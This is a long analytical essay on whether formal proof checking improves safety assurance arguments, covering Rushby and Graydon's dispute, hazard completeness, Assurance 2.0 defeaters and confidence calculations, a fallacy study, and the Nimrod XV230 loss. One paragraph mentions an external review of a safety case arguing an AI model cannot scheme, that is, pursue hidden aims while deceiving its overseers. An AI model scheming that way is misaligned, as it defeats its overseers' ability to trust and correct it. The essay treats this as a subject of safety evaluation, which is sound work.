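The proof has become easier. The developers no longer need a fault tree or integrity records for H2, and the proof no longer uses the limit of one in a million per year. The proof fails if they list a hazard without dealing with it, but leaving the hazard off the list lets it succeed with less work. With an empty list, the prover could derive `safe` from the appropriateness of the claim alone, since a system trivially handles every member of an empty set.

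A simple software check could compare the project's hazard log with the formal argument and report if H2 appears only in the log. This would catch a copying error, but not a hazard missing from both.

Rushby also points to model checkers, programs that explore every state a model of a system can reach. Engineers who work by hand have to concentrate on the paths they consider likely to be interesting, and may overlook an unusual sequence of events that leads to an accident. A model checker can search every path, which makes the analysis more complete, but only for paths that are in the model and outcomes that somebody has already described as bad. If the model leaves out the effect of heat on a sensor, the search will not find an accident caused by that effect.

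Completeness is easier to establish for things designers have created. Rushby gives the example of arguing that an aircraft component is safe in the air, on the ground and in transition between them, which assumes there are no other operating modes. If those modes are settings in the software, someone can inspect the code and confirm that there are exactly three. A list of hazards is harder to check because nobody has written a complete list of the ways a system can hurt people to compare it with.

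### Moving the doubt about hazards

Rewriting "the developers adequately sought hazards" as "the developers found all hazards" makes the hazard argument deductive but, as Graydon objects, only moves the induction elsewhere. As a hypothetical example, suppose an auditor is certain that the developers searched adequately and managed every hazard they found, but thinks an adequate search for this kind of system has a 90% chance of finding every hazard. The rewording moves the auditor's 10% doubt from the inference to the premise that the developers found all hazards.

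| Premise about hazards | Confidence in the premise | Confidence that the conclusion follows | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developers adequately sought hazards | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| The developers found all hazards | 90% | 100% | 90% |

A proof checker can now certify the step, but the auditor has no more reason to believe the conclusion than before, because the missing 10% is now in the premise instead of the inference.

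Bloomfield and Rushby's treatment follows this pattern. When an argument divides a claim by hazard, they require a side-claim that the developers have identified all the hazards and considered them both individually and in combination. They suggest that evidence that the developers diligently used a well-accepted method of hazard analysis might support this side-claim, which means the argument still relies on the old inductive premise, one level further down.

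Rushby would accept this description. He wants to confine all the uncertainty to the assessment of evidence, and he acknowledges that the argument as a whole remains inductive.

The drawback of relocation is that, in his scheme, once the evidence for a premise passes a threshold of credibility, the rest of the argument treats the premise as simply true. An executive who reads "the developers found all hazards" near the top of the case sees no sign of the 10%, whereas "adequately sought" would at least suggest it.

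There is little disagreement about how to identify hazards, which Rushby leaves to human judgment. Engineers support that judgment with checklists and methods such as HAZOP, in which a team works through a design with prompts such as "more", "less" and "none" to think of ways it could deviate from the plan. In 2013, Rushby wrote that he expected completeness, such as the claim that developers have identified all the hazards, to be much harder to justify than validity.

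### Can reviewers judge premises one at a time?

Rushby and Graydon agree that people have to review the premises but disagree about how. Rushby wrote in 2010 that once a tool has assured reviewers that the overall argument is sound, they can concentrate on each item of evidence and each assumption "in isolation", which he considered valuable. Graydon replies that people given the informal parts of a partly formalized argument also need to see how the argument uses each premise.

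His example is an execution time that engineers measured while falsely assuming that nothing ever interrupts the task. As an invented illustration of why the use matters, suppose that the 250 in `wcet(task_1, 250)` is in milliseconds, that the task has a deadline of 400 milliseconds, and that more urgent tasks can interrupt it for up to 200 milliseconds.

- One engineer compares 250 with 400 and concludes that the task meets its deadline. This is wrong, since with interruptions it could take 450.
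- Another engineer adds 200 for interruptions, gets 450, and concludes that the task might miss its deadline. This is right.

Both engineers use the same premise with the same evidence. A reviewer who sees only the measurement might reject it because it ignores interruptions, although the second engineer needs exactly that figure. Or the reviewer might accept it because it is careful, and never learn that the first engineer has misused it.

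An advocate could answer that the premise was badly written. If it were named `uninterrupted_time`, the first engineer would need a rule that a task meets its deadline whenever its uninterrupted time is shorter than the deadline. A reviewer who knows something about timing could see that this rule is false without looking at anything else. On this view, isolation works as long as every premise states all the conditions it depends on. But authors tend to leave out conditions they haven't noticed.

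Rushby's later position is less strict than "in isolation" suggests, since the step-by-step review he recommended in 2015 includes checking that the case uses each claim in the same sense throughout. A reviewer who checked the word "bank" this way would catch the error in the Desert Bank example. This brings Rushby much closer to Graydon's position, although his review still examines one claim at a time.

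The adequacy of evidence is harder to judge locally, because it depends on the consequences of being wrong, which may be visible only several levels up in the argument. In a GSN or CAE diagram, a reviewer can trace the path from an item of evidence to the claims that rest on it. Rushby proposes that the reviewer remove the premise and rerun the proof. Graydon objects that Rushby doesn't explain what to do when the error is a matter of degree, such as an execution time that is slightly too low.

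If the formalization includes the arithmetic, the reviewer can change a number in a premise instead of deleting the premise. With a deadline of 400 and interruptions of 200, the proof succeeds for any uninterrupted time up to 200 and fails above it. The reviewer can then see how much error the argument can tolerate, which people often get wrong when they trace a long chain by eye. The proof doesn't show how large the measurement error is likely to be.

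A recent review of a real safety case combined the two approaches. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how outside reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that a model is unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims while deceiving its overseers. Two reviewers each took a separate branch, assessed the logical validity of every element, and then critiqued each other's work. The wider analysis found poorly defined terms and missing side-warrants, which are statements that explain why a set of subclaims is enough to support a claim. Both problems concern the connection between parts of the argument, which suggests that reviewers with only a list of premises would have struggled to find them. But nobody gave the same case to such reviewers, so the example doesn't settle the dispute.

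### The most that checking can add

A sound argument is a valid one with true premises, so the probability that an argument is sound is

P(sound) = P(valid) × P(premises true given valid).

Perfect checking can raise the first factor to 1, but it doesn't directly change the second, so the second factor is the upper limit on what checking alone can achieve. Two cases with invented numbers show how much the benefit of checking depends on where the errors are.

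| Where most errors are | P(valid) | P(premises true given valid) | P(sound) without checking | P(sound) with perfect checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the premises | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.588 | 0.60 |
| In the logic | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.90 |

Perfect checking raises the share of sound arguments by 1.2 percentage points in the first case and 27 in the second. These figures assume that developers repair every invalid argument and that the premises of repaired arguments are true as often as those of the others. The second assumption is probably generous, since a repair usually means adding a premise, and the new premise might be something like the deadline rule. If a regulator instead rejected every invalid argument, the share of the remaining arguments that were sound would be exactly 0.60 in the first case and 0.90 in the second.

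Even careful engineers can end up with a figure as low as 0.60 for the premises. If an argument needs 50 independent premises and each is 99% likely to be true, the probability that all of them are true is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 0.61. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of their cyber misuse argument with only seven components, and found that they needed 99.3% confidence in each component to be 95% confident in the fragment's conclusion. They note that this result depends on the components being independent and all necessary, and that an argument with several lines of support for the same claim might do better.

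Which case is closer to reality is an empirical question. Graydon reports that none of the kinds of fallacy Greenwell and colleagues found in three real safety arguments was strictly formal, which points towards the first case. Rushby traces software-related incidents in commercial aircraft to problems with requirements. This supports the first case too, but only by analogy, because it concerns faults in systems rather than in the arguments about them.

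The formula also leaves out any effect formalization has on the people who review the premises. Rushby hopes that reviewers who no longer have to check the logic will do a better job on the evidence. In the first case, if this raised the second factor from 0.60 to 0.70, it would add ten percentage points, far more than the 1.2 from checking. But the translation could use up time that reviewers would have spent on the evidence, or the word "proved" could make them less suspicious. If the second factor fell to 0.55 as a result, perfect checking would leave fewer sound arguments than no checking.

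## Attempts to bring doubt and evidence strength into the formal argument

A proof checker takes the premises as given, so Rushby and Robin Bloomfield, who co-founded Adelard, the consultancy behind CAE, have tried to build more scrutiny of the premises into the argument itself. Their programme, set out in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), keeps Rushby's insistence on deductive steps, but authors write their claims in ordinary language, record doubts on the diagram, and weigh each piece of evidence against the possibility that the claim is false. It is the most developed answer so far to objections like Graydon's.

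### Five kinds of step

In most safety arguments, authors can connect claims in whatever way they find persuasive. Bloomfield and Rushby allow only five kinds of step, which they call building blocks. The hypothetical examples below use Holloway's control system.

| Block | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Replaces a vague claim with a more precise one | "The system is acceptably safe" rests on "The system keeps every hazard within its probability limit" |
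| Substitution | Carries a claim over from one object or property to another | "The installed system meets the limit for H2" rests on "The design meets the limit for H2" |
| Decomposition | Divides a claim over parts, hazards, periods and so on | "The system handles all its hazards" rests on one claim for each hazard |
| Calculation | Works out a value from other values | The probability of H2 rests on the failure rates of the components |
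| Evidence incorporation | Connects evidence to a claim about what it measured | "The tests covered every branch of the code" rests on the test records |

The restriction gives reviewers a standard question for each step. For a decomposition, they ask whether the parts add up to the whole, and for the substitution above, they ask whether the installed system matches the design. Bloomfield and Rushby later added a sixth block, which establishes a claim by refuting its negation.

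Each claim is a sentence in natural language, and the logic treats the whole sentence as a single symbol. Complicated reasoning, such as a proof that some code meets its specification, happens outside the argument and enters it as evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby call this style "natural language deductivism", a name that a critic coined as an insult. Readers can follow such an argument without knowing symbolic logic, which removes one of the drawbacks of Rushby's earlier proposal.

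It also removes some of the checking. In Rushby's 2010 formalization, deleting the premise that the system handles H2 made the proof fail. If someone deletes that claim and everything beneath it from an Assurance 2.0 diagram, the diagram still passes the tool's structural check, so a person has to notice that the remaining claims about H1 and H3 are not enough to establish the claim above them.

### A side-claim and a defeater

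Side-claims are meant to help that person. A side-claim states the conditions under which a step is deductive. For the step that divides the control system's safety by hazard, the pieces are:

- Parent claim: The system handles all its hazards.
- Subclaims: The system handles H1. The system handles H2. The system handles H3.
- Side-claim: H1, H2 and H3 are all the hazards, and the argument considers them both individually and in combination.

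The step then has the form (side-claim and subclaims) ⇒ parent claim. Logically the side-claim is another premise, but Bloomfield and Rushby give it a separate place because much of the remaining doubt about an argument often lies in such conditions. If an author can't find a side-claim that makes the step deductive, *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends labeling the step as inductive and taking special care over it.

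A reviewer who doubts any part of the diagram can attach a defeater to it. In Rushby's 2013 proposal, a defeater was a switch that turned a premise off, but it is now a claim that can have its own argument beneath it. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) gives an example in which a defeater challenges a decomposition's side-claim on the grounds that the decomposition overlooks some cases. For the control system, a reviewer could attach the defeater "The hazard analysis left out maintenance" to the side-claim about hazards.

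Before anyone investigates, the tool marks the side-claim, its parent, and every claim above them as unsupported, so the developers can't call the case complete. What happens next depends on what the developers find when they investigate.

- They may find that the system can restart while a technician is working on it. The defeater is then true, and the side-claim stays unsupported. The developers fit a lockout switch, add the restart as H4 with its own evidence, and mark the defeater as addressed.
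- They may instead find that the analysis did consider maintenance, under another heading. They add an argument that refutes the defeater, and the claims above regain their support. The defeater stays in the file for the next reviewer who has the same worry.

In the first case, the tool marks the parent claim "unsupported" rather than "false". Marking it "false" would commit the formal fallacy of denying the antecedent ("if A then B; not A; therefore not B").

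The developers can also accept a doubt as a residual risk if they can justify treating it as insignificant. For example, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that ten unresolved minor warnings from automated code analysis might be acceptable where a hundred would not be.

### When to stop looking for doubts

The standard for finishing work is "indefeasible" confidence, a term from epistemology. Developers and reviewers must be confident that no credible new information would change their decision. This is less than certainty, since known doubts can remain if they are too small to matter.

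This standard is hard to apply because it asks people to judge information they don't have. Reviewers who never thought about maintenance would feel no less confident than reviewers who had considered it and found nothing wrong. According to *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), Goodenough and colleagues proposed reporting confidence as the number of resolved defeaters out of the total, so a case might score "nine out of ten". Counting defeaters doesn't solve the problem, because a cursory review that raised only one defeater and resolved it would score one out of one.

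Bloomfield and colleagues compare defeaters in an argument to hazards in a system. The comparison suggests that defeaters raise the same completeness problem as hazards, since nobody has a complete list of possible doubts. Their report on defeaters leaves methods for searching systematically to another document. Barrett and colleagues compiled a checklist of possible defeaters for their cyber misuse argument and recommended that people from outside the company look for more. Other researchers have tried asking language models to suggest defeaters.

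### Rules about what the claims mean

*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) describes a related project that gives software some access to the content of the claims. The person writing the assurance case records an object, a property and an environment for each claim. For example, "ArduCopter software is fit for purpose in its intended environment", a claim about open-source drone software, becomes the object `arducopter_software`, the property `fit_for_purpose` and the environment `arducopterEnv`. A plugin translates the whole case into a logic program, and a reasoning engine called s(CASP) tests it against rules that people have written.

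Some rules check for contradictions, such as a claim that a component has no vulnerabilities and another that mentions its residual security risks. Adequacy rules list the support required for a claim. For example, a claim that testing conforms to DO-178C must be supported by claims that the tests covered the requirements, that the software passed them, and that they exercised enough of the code's structure. Completeness rules check for objects that lack a property every object of their type should have. One such rule for the ArduCopter required every assessment to have a completed process, and s(CASP) reported that the security assessment had none.

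A completeness rule could restore the check missing from the diagram by requiring a claim that the system handles each listed hazard. If the author had listed H1, H2 and H3, the rule would catch the deletion of H2's branch. But the engine takes the list from the author, so it can't find a fourth hazard that the author left out.

The effect on equivocation is similar. Authors who must choose an object and a property for every claim may notice that two teams mean different things by "response time". If they record both meanings as `response_time`, the program will treat them as the same, just as Rushby's prover would. Murugesan and colleagues open with a small case that a student called Tim is a safe driver, and point out that it leaves out the condition of his car. Their software could report this omission only if someone had already written a rule that safe driving requires a sound car.

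### How much a test result shows

In Rushby's 2010 scheme, reviewers could accept a document or reject it. Assurance 2.0 also asks how well the evidence separates the claim from its negation. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who worked on it with Alan Turing while they were breaking codes in the Second World War:

Good(C, E) = log [ P(E given C) / P(E given not C) ]

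Here C is the claim and E is the evidence. The measure is zero if the evidence is equally likely whether or not the claim is true, and it rises as the evidence becomes less likely if the claim is false.

To illustrate with invented numbers, let C be the claim "the braking task always meets its deadline" and let E be a pass in a set of tests. Suppose that software for which C is true passes 95% of the time and fails the other 5% because of false alarms from the test equipment. Software that sometimes misses the deadline might pass 60% of the time if the tests run each task by itself, but only 5% of the time if they keep the processor busy with other work.

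| P(E given C) | P(E given not C) | Ratio | Good's measure (base 10) | Confidence in C, if 50% before | Confidence in C, if 90% before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.58 | 0.20 | 61% | 93% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 1.28 | 95% | 99.4% |

The last column shows why confidence alone can mislead. An engineer who was already 90% sure of the software can report 93% confidence after the weak tests, which sounds respectable even though the tests contributed almost nothing.

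The same reasoning supports using varied evidence. Once software has passed one set of tests, further passes of the same kind are expected and add little. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend looking for evidence that, even given the first results, would be surprising if the claim were false. After testing, this might be static analysis, which examines the code without running it.

An expert still has to estimate the likelihoods, because nobody is likely to have records of how often faulty braking software passes a particular set of tests. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a verbal scale on which "surprised" stands for 0.1 and "very surprised" for 0.01. Choosing one over the other changes the ratio by a factor of ten and the measure by 1, which is nearly the whole difference between the two sets of tests in the table. Bloomfield and Rushby also allow reviewers to use the ideas without numbers, which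 may be better. Asking "how often would bad software pass this?" draws attention to the weakness of the first set of tests even if nobody can give a precise answer.

Bloomfield and Rushby also reply to the worry that people are bad at probability. In an experiment, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a former philosophy student who cared about social justice. Most people rated "Linda is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller", although two things can't be more probable together than either is alone. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer the interpretation that people were judging how well the description supported each statement, which is what confirmation measures capture. This is only partly reassuring, because the description gives no reason to think that Linda works in a bank, so a compound claim can score well on support even when one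 part has none. They therefore require support for every part of a compound claim.

### Putting a number on the whole argument

Other researchers have tried to calculate a single figure for confidence in the top claim. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 such proposals in 2017. Five used Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of one statement depends on others. Five used Dempster-Shafer theory or similar methods, in which some belief can stay uncommitted, and two used other methods. Graydon and Holloway changed the inputs or structure of the proposals' published examples and checked whether the results still made sense. They found that all 12 methods could produce implausible results. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) discusses several of the altered examples.

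- In a belief network by Zhao and colleagues, confidence that the list of hazards was complete started at 85%, and confidence that the system was safe came out at 89.460%. When Graydon and Holloway cut the first figure to 0.01%, the second fell only to 86.404%.
- Some methods in effect take an average. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% give a parent claim 72.5%. Replacing the stronger subclaim with ten smaller ones, each at 95%, raises this to 90.9%.
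- If 19 of 20 subclaims have high confidence and one has very low confidence, many of the methods still give the parent claim high confidence.

The first example is particularly damaging because a decision-maker can learn very little about safety from a number that barely changes when the hazard list becomes worthless.

Rushby and Bloomfield argue that these methods go wrong by trying to measure confidence in an argument while also, implicitly, deciding whether its logic holds. They would have reviewers first decide whether the argument is sound, and calculate confidence only if it is. A hazard list with 0.01% confidence would never reach the calculation, because no reviewer would have accepted it as true.

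This method deals with the extreme examples but less well with moderate ones. For a claim divided by hazard, Bloomfield and Rushby calculate confidence as a weighted average across the subclaims. With 20 equally important subclaims, 19 at 99% and one at 60%, the parent claim gets 97%. The doubtful subclaim is included only if reviewers count it as true, and the method sets no minimum confidence for that.

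They have also had to replace their own method of calculating confidence. Their first method multiplied the confidence in all the subclaims, and a more cautious version added up the doubts. In August 2025 they withdrew both from general use because the results took almost no account of the argument's structure. Deleting a branch even raised the confidence in the top claim. The new method calculates confidence differently depending on why a claim has several subclaims.

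| Reason for several subclaims | Calculation | Bloomfield and Rushby's example |
|---|---|---|
| They cover separate hazards | Average, weighted by each hazard's share of the risk | 90%, 95% and 80%, with weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, give 90.5% |
| They support the same claim by different methods | Multiply the doubts | 95% from testing and 90% from static analysis give 99.5% |

In both cases they then multiply by the confidence in the side-claim. Confidence in the parent claim therefore can't exceed confidence in the hazard list, which fixes the fault in Zhao and colleagues' example. With the original 85% confidence in the list, the new method gives 76.5% confidence in safety.

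Multiplying the doubts assumes that the methods fail independently. Bloomfield and Rushby show that this assumption can matter a lot when confidence is low. Two subclaims at 49% confidence each give a combined confidence of 74% if they are independent, but it could be anywhere from 49% to 98% if they are not.

Barrett and colleagues used the two withdrawn methods to calculate how confident they had to be in each component of their cyber misuse fragment. The withdrawal doesn't entirely invalidate their result. Bloomfield and Rushby use the seven-day shutdown step from the same argument as an example of where multiplying confidence is still correct, because every activity in that step has to succeed.

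### A calculation that keeps ignorance separate

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) uses Subjective Logic, which splits an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty values that add up to 1. The paper's standard formula gives a belief of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.1 for 18 favorable observations and no unfavorable ones. Nine of each give 0.45 for belief, 0.45 for disbelief and 0.1 for uncertainty. With no observations, uncertainty is 1. A single probability of 50% could describe either of the last two cases, but a reviewer would want to respond to them differently.

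"Compositional" means that the opinion about the whole argument is calculated step by step from the opinions about its parts, using a rule for each kind of link. One rule applies when a goal needs all its sub-goals, another when any one of them is enough, and another when several sources support the same claim. Each link is also assigned an opinion about the inference itself, so the calculation includes doubt about that step.

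Herd and colleagues tried the rules on one small GSN argument with three items of evidence. They set the belief in each inference at 0.95 and varied the evidence.

| Evidence | Belief in top claim | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely uncertain | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Completely believed | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Mixed | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

They also varied the opinion about an assumption attached to the top goal, and confidence in the goal fell as confidence in the assumption fell. This tests whether the arithmetic responds sensibly to its inputs, but not whether arguments that score 0.86 are right more often than those that score 0.74, because the example doesn't describe a real system. They didn't try the kinds of alteration that Graydon and Holloway had used, although some of the 12 proposals relied on the same family of methods. They acknowledge that some of their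 rules assume independent evidence, which is often unrealistic when several measurements come from the same dataset, and that experts would have to supply more opinions as an argument grows.

### What Assurance 2.0 changes, and who has tried it

Assurance 2.0 addresses the adequacy of evidence more than the other gaps left by checking an argument's form. A reviewer who has to say what a test measured, and how often a bad system would pass it, has a good chance of seeing that unit tests can't show that a system meets a deadline. Assurance 2.0 helps with words that have two meanings only if somebody records the meanings separately. It makes hazard completeness an explicit side-claim that reviewers can challenge and put a number on, but it can't find a missing hazard or show that the number is right.

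These are judgments about the design, and there is little evidence yet of how it works in practice. Murugesan and colleagues, including Bloomfield and Rushby, report "positive feedback" from people who wrote and evaluated cases for aircraft and nuclear reactors. But they built the software themselves, and favorable opinions don't show how many errors it found or missed.

In an outside trial, Barrett and colleagues found it hard to put numbers on confidence, but thought that trying to do so could improve a safety case. To make the estimates reproducible, they had language models act as a panel of experts, though such a panel could give the same answer every time and still be wrong. They applied the method to a published template for a cyber misuse argument but did not compare the result with an ordinary review of the same argument, so the trial can't show whether using side-claims, defeaters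 and confirmation measures helps reviewers find more faults.

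## Which errors appear in real safety arguments

The usefulness of formal checking depends on how common the errors it catches are, so both sides of the dispute need to know which errors occur in practice. Both cite the same small 2006 study, *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues suspected from analyzing accidents that faulty reasoning is common in safety arguments, and they ran the study to test this. One of those accidents was a major airline crash in which a system that warns when aircraft are flying too low had failed.

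### Three arguments and two reviewers

Greenwell, Holloway and colleagues found eight publicly available safety arguments from fields such as air traffic control, railways and nuclear engineering. They chose three that people without expert knowledge of the field could follow.

- The separation argument concerns a plan to reduce the minimum vertical distance between aircraft over Europe, to make room for more traffic. The reviewers read nine pages of GSN from an appendix and left out the prose of the main document.
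- The waste argument concerns a proposed store for radioactive waste in Opalinus Clay, a geological formation in Switzerland. It claims that the clay is stable enough to keep the store safe for at least ten million years, and takes up 22 pages of bulleted prose.
- The airspace argument concerns a proposal to run European air traffic control as one system instead of a patchwork of national ones. The reviewers read two pages of GSN, which contained two alternative arguments that the airspace would be safe.

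Two of the authors read all three independently. They highlighted any reasoning that looked faulty and wrote a note explaining each problem. They then pooled their notes and agreed on which ones identified real fallacies. They did not assess whether the systems were safe.

| Fallacy | Separation | Waste | Airspace | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the wrong reasons | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Fallacious use of language | 4 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
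| Omission of key evidence | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Red herring | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Hasty generalization | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Fallacy of composition | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 29 | 2 | 14 | 45 |

The totals match the seven figures in Graydon's critique. But the largest is misleading, because 15 of the 16 "wrong reasons" are the same inference, repeated in the separation argument. Counting that inference once leaves 31 distinct flaws, and ambiguous language becomes the most common kind.

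The separation argument also contains a good example of wrong reasons. One of its claims is that there is enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training is valid. The claim has four supporting statements, but only one is about validity. The other three are statements that somebody has specified various aspects of the training, which would be equally true of a bad training program.

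In the airspace argument, both reviewers found a fallacy of composition, which means inferring that a whole has some property because its parts do. The airspace could be dangerous even if every region followed its own rules, and neither version of the argument deals with what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region.

The reviewers found the waste argument the most convincing of the three. They had milder complaints about it, for example that it contains no evidence for its claim that uncertainties are treated pessimistically.

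The two GSN arguments contain 43 of the 45 flaws in half as many pages as the prose argument. This is not good evidence against the notation, because both GSN arguments were preliminary documents and the reviewers skipped the prose around the diagrams, which may have contained some of the missing definitions and evidence.

### How far the reviewers agreed

Of the 45 flaws in the final count, one reviewer had found 27 and the other 26, but only eight were on both lists. Part of the disagreement arose because one reviewer marked a repeated inference in the separation argument only the first few times, while the other marked it every time. But even if that inference counts only once, only five of the 31 distinct flaws were on both lists. Each reviewer also marked two passages in the separation argument as ambiguous, with no overlap. One reviewer found no flaws in the waste argument.

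Graydon points out that the reviewers were unlikely to agree perfectly, since one bad step can fit the definitions of several fallacies. This explains why they might label a flaw differently, but not why one of them would fail to mark it. The final count includes only flaws that both accepted after discussion, so each reviewer accepted many that he had not marked himself. This suggests that they mostly overlooked flaws rather than disagreed about them, although people may also be inclined to accept a colleague's objection.

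### What a checker would have found

The table below applies the three kinds of automatic check to each type of flaw. The last column largely follows Graydon's analysis.

| Fallacy | Syntax check | Type check | Proof check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reasons | No | Only if a pattern specified what kind of support the claim needs | Fails until the author adds a rule from these reasons to the claim |
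| Language | No | No | No, if both meanings share a symbol |
| Omitted evidence | Only if a claim has nothing beneath it | No | Only if a rule calls for the missing evidence |
| Red herring | No | No | Can show that the proof didn't use the premise, unless the author added a rule that uses it |
| Hasty generalization | No | No | Fails until the author adds a rule from some cases to all cases |
| Wrong conclusion | No | No | Fails until the author adds a rule that leads to this conclusion |
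| Composition | No | No | Fails until the author adds a rule from the parts to the whole |

The failures in the last column don't show that the proof checker can tell bad steps from good ones, because it would fail most of the good steps too. People wrote these arguments informally, and few of the steps are deductive as they stand. Once somebody supplied the missing rules, the checker would accept "if somebody has specified the training, its design is valid" as readily as the good ones. Graydon concludes that formalization might turn such errors into false premises, or move them into the informal part of the argument, but that only human review can catch them.

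The checks would have been better at exposing irrelevant material. If the author had written a rule that used only the one relevant statement about flight crew training, PVS's list of the axioms behind the proof would have omitted the other three, and a reviewer could have seen that they contributed nothing. If the author had drawn the waste argument as a diagram with nothing beneath the claim about treating uncertainties pessimistically, a structural check could also have flagged that claim, but citing almost any document would have satisfied the check.

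### Three uses of one study

In 2013, Rushby cited the study's finding that the reviewers found fallacies in all three safety cases but differed considerably over what they were. He inferred that human review is "not particularly reliable" and that mechanized support could make it more precise. The study supports the first inference, at least for these two reviewers. The second is harder to draw, because a proof checker would accept most of the flaws they overlooked as soon as somebody wrote the necessary rule. Unreliable reviewers are also a reason to use more reviewers or give them better guidance. Greenwell and colleagues offered guidance by compiling a list of 33 fallacies, in eight groups, for safety professionals with no training in logic.

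Sokolsky, Lee and Heimdahl (2011) relied on the study more directly in exploring the use of first-order logic for arguments about medical devices. Graydon quotes their claims that logical fallacies are common in assurance cases, for which they cite Greenwell's paper, and that formalization would capture them. But they define logical fallacies as "inconsistent arguments that cannot be true regardless of what is being argued", whereas Greenwell's paper uses the term for any faulty reasoning and describes the fallacies it found as informal in its conclusion. Their argument therefore equivocates on "logical fallacies", an error that no proof checker would detect.

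Graydon cites the same counts as evidence against formalization, because none of the seven types is strictly formal. His point is slightly stronger because the study took its descriptions from a textbook by the philosopher T. Edward Damer that also covers formal fallacies, so the reviewers could have used those labels but didn't. The list of 33 fallacies adds no further support, because Greenwell and colleagues left formal fallacies off it on the assumption that they were unlikely to appear in safety arguments.

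Graydon's point is weaker against Rushby than against Sokolsky and colleagues, because a prover can catch some errors that reviewers would label informal. For example, deleting the claim about H2 from the control-system argument makes Rushby's proof fail, but a reviewer using Damer's book would probably call the gap an omission of key evidence, which counts as informal. A prover could also catch some of the five omissions in the study and some of the other flaws, but the paper describes only a few of the 45 flaws in enough detail to tell.

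The study also cannot show whether reviewers are good at noticing formal fallacies, which Graydon says remains unknown. The two reviewers reported none, but each missed many of the other's findings, so they could have missed formal fallacies too.

All of these findings come from three arguments that were chosen partly because they were easy to read. Two of the paper's authors reviewed them. Both already suspected that fallacies were common, and one knew more about logic than the other. The paper doesn't give the total number of inferences in the three arguments, so nobody can turn the 45 flaws into an error rate or compare it with the rate in other safety cases.

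### Errors of syntax and pattern use

In 2015, Graydon found even less evidence about errors in drawing diagrams or filling in patterns. Four of the papers he surveyed proposed formalizing the syntax of graphical arguments, but none showed that authors often leave out claims when they fill in a pattern, or replace the same placeholder with incompatible text in different places. He also knew of no evidence that a simple manual review would miss such errors. Greenwell's reviewers reported no errors of this kind, but they were looking for bad reasoning and may have ignored badly drawn diagrams.

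Even specialists make mistakes about the rules of GSN. Graydon's survey mentions two, both in papers that proposed a formalization. One is a rule by Denney and colleagues that wrongly forbids goals from supporting other goals. The other is a goal in an automatically generated argument that reads "Formal proof that Quat4::quat(NED, Body) holds for Fc.cpp". GSN requires a goal to be a statement that is true or false, but this is a noun phrase. Neither mistake would make an aircraft less safe, and two examples don't show how common such mistakes are.

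Even if syntax errors are rare, automation might save time. Denney and Pai expected that if engineers and certifiers could rely on a tool to fill in patterns correctly, they would have more time to look for fallacies and decide what evidence they needed. Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016), in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, note that people review safety arguments by hand and that their expertise is expensive. But Graydon found that Denney and Pai had no direct evidence of reduced effort.

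### The Nimrod safety case

Greenwell's study counts flaws in documents, and many of those flaws may never have put anyone in danger. The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod shows which failings mattered in a fatal accident. On September 2, 2006, the reconnaissance aircraft XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely overflowed during the refueling and ignited on a hot air duct. *The Nimrod Review* (2009) was an independent inquiry into the loss by Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer.

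Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the inquiry's executive summary, which calls the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases and left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", but gave its customer the impression that it had finished. Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot duct, was both open and unclassified. The Ministry of Defence's project team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed it off without reading any of them. The project team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's former leader later said that the analysis had graded an explosion in that part of the aircraft as "improbable", and that a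 higher grade would have led to further action.

Most of these faults concern hazards, evidence or review.

| Fault | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| BAE Systems didn't properly assess H73 | Hazards |
| The safety case ignored the lack of a fire suppression system near the duct | Hazards |
| The project team rated H73 "Tolerable" on inadequate grounds | Evidence |
| People assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years | Evidence |
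| The project team and QinetiQ approved reports they had not read properly | Review |
| The crews and engineers who operated the aircraft had no part in the work | Review |
| People treated the case as complete with 40% of its hazards open | Inference |

A proof checker would have caught the last fault, since a proof in Rushby's style would have failed for H73 and for every other hazard that nobody had claimed to have handled. This might have been valuable, since the customer didn't know how much work remained, but counting the open entries in the hazard log would have revealed the same thing. Once the project team had rated H73 "Tolerable", it could have supplied the missing premise, and the proof would have succeeded without any change to the aircraft. Reviewers who sign off reports without reading them would probably approve axioms the same way, although there would at least be a record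 of who had vouched for H73.

The safety case listed the fatal hazard and gave it a number, but nobody assessed it properly. The inquiry nonetheless criticized the safety case for missing the key dangers.

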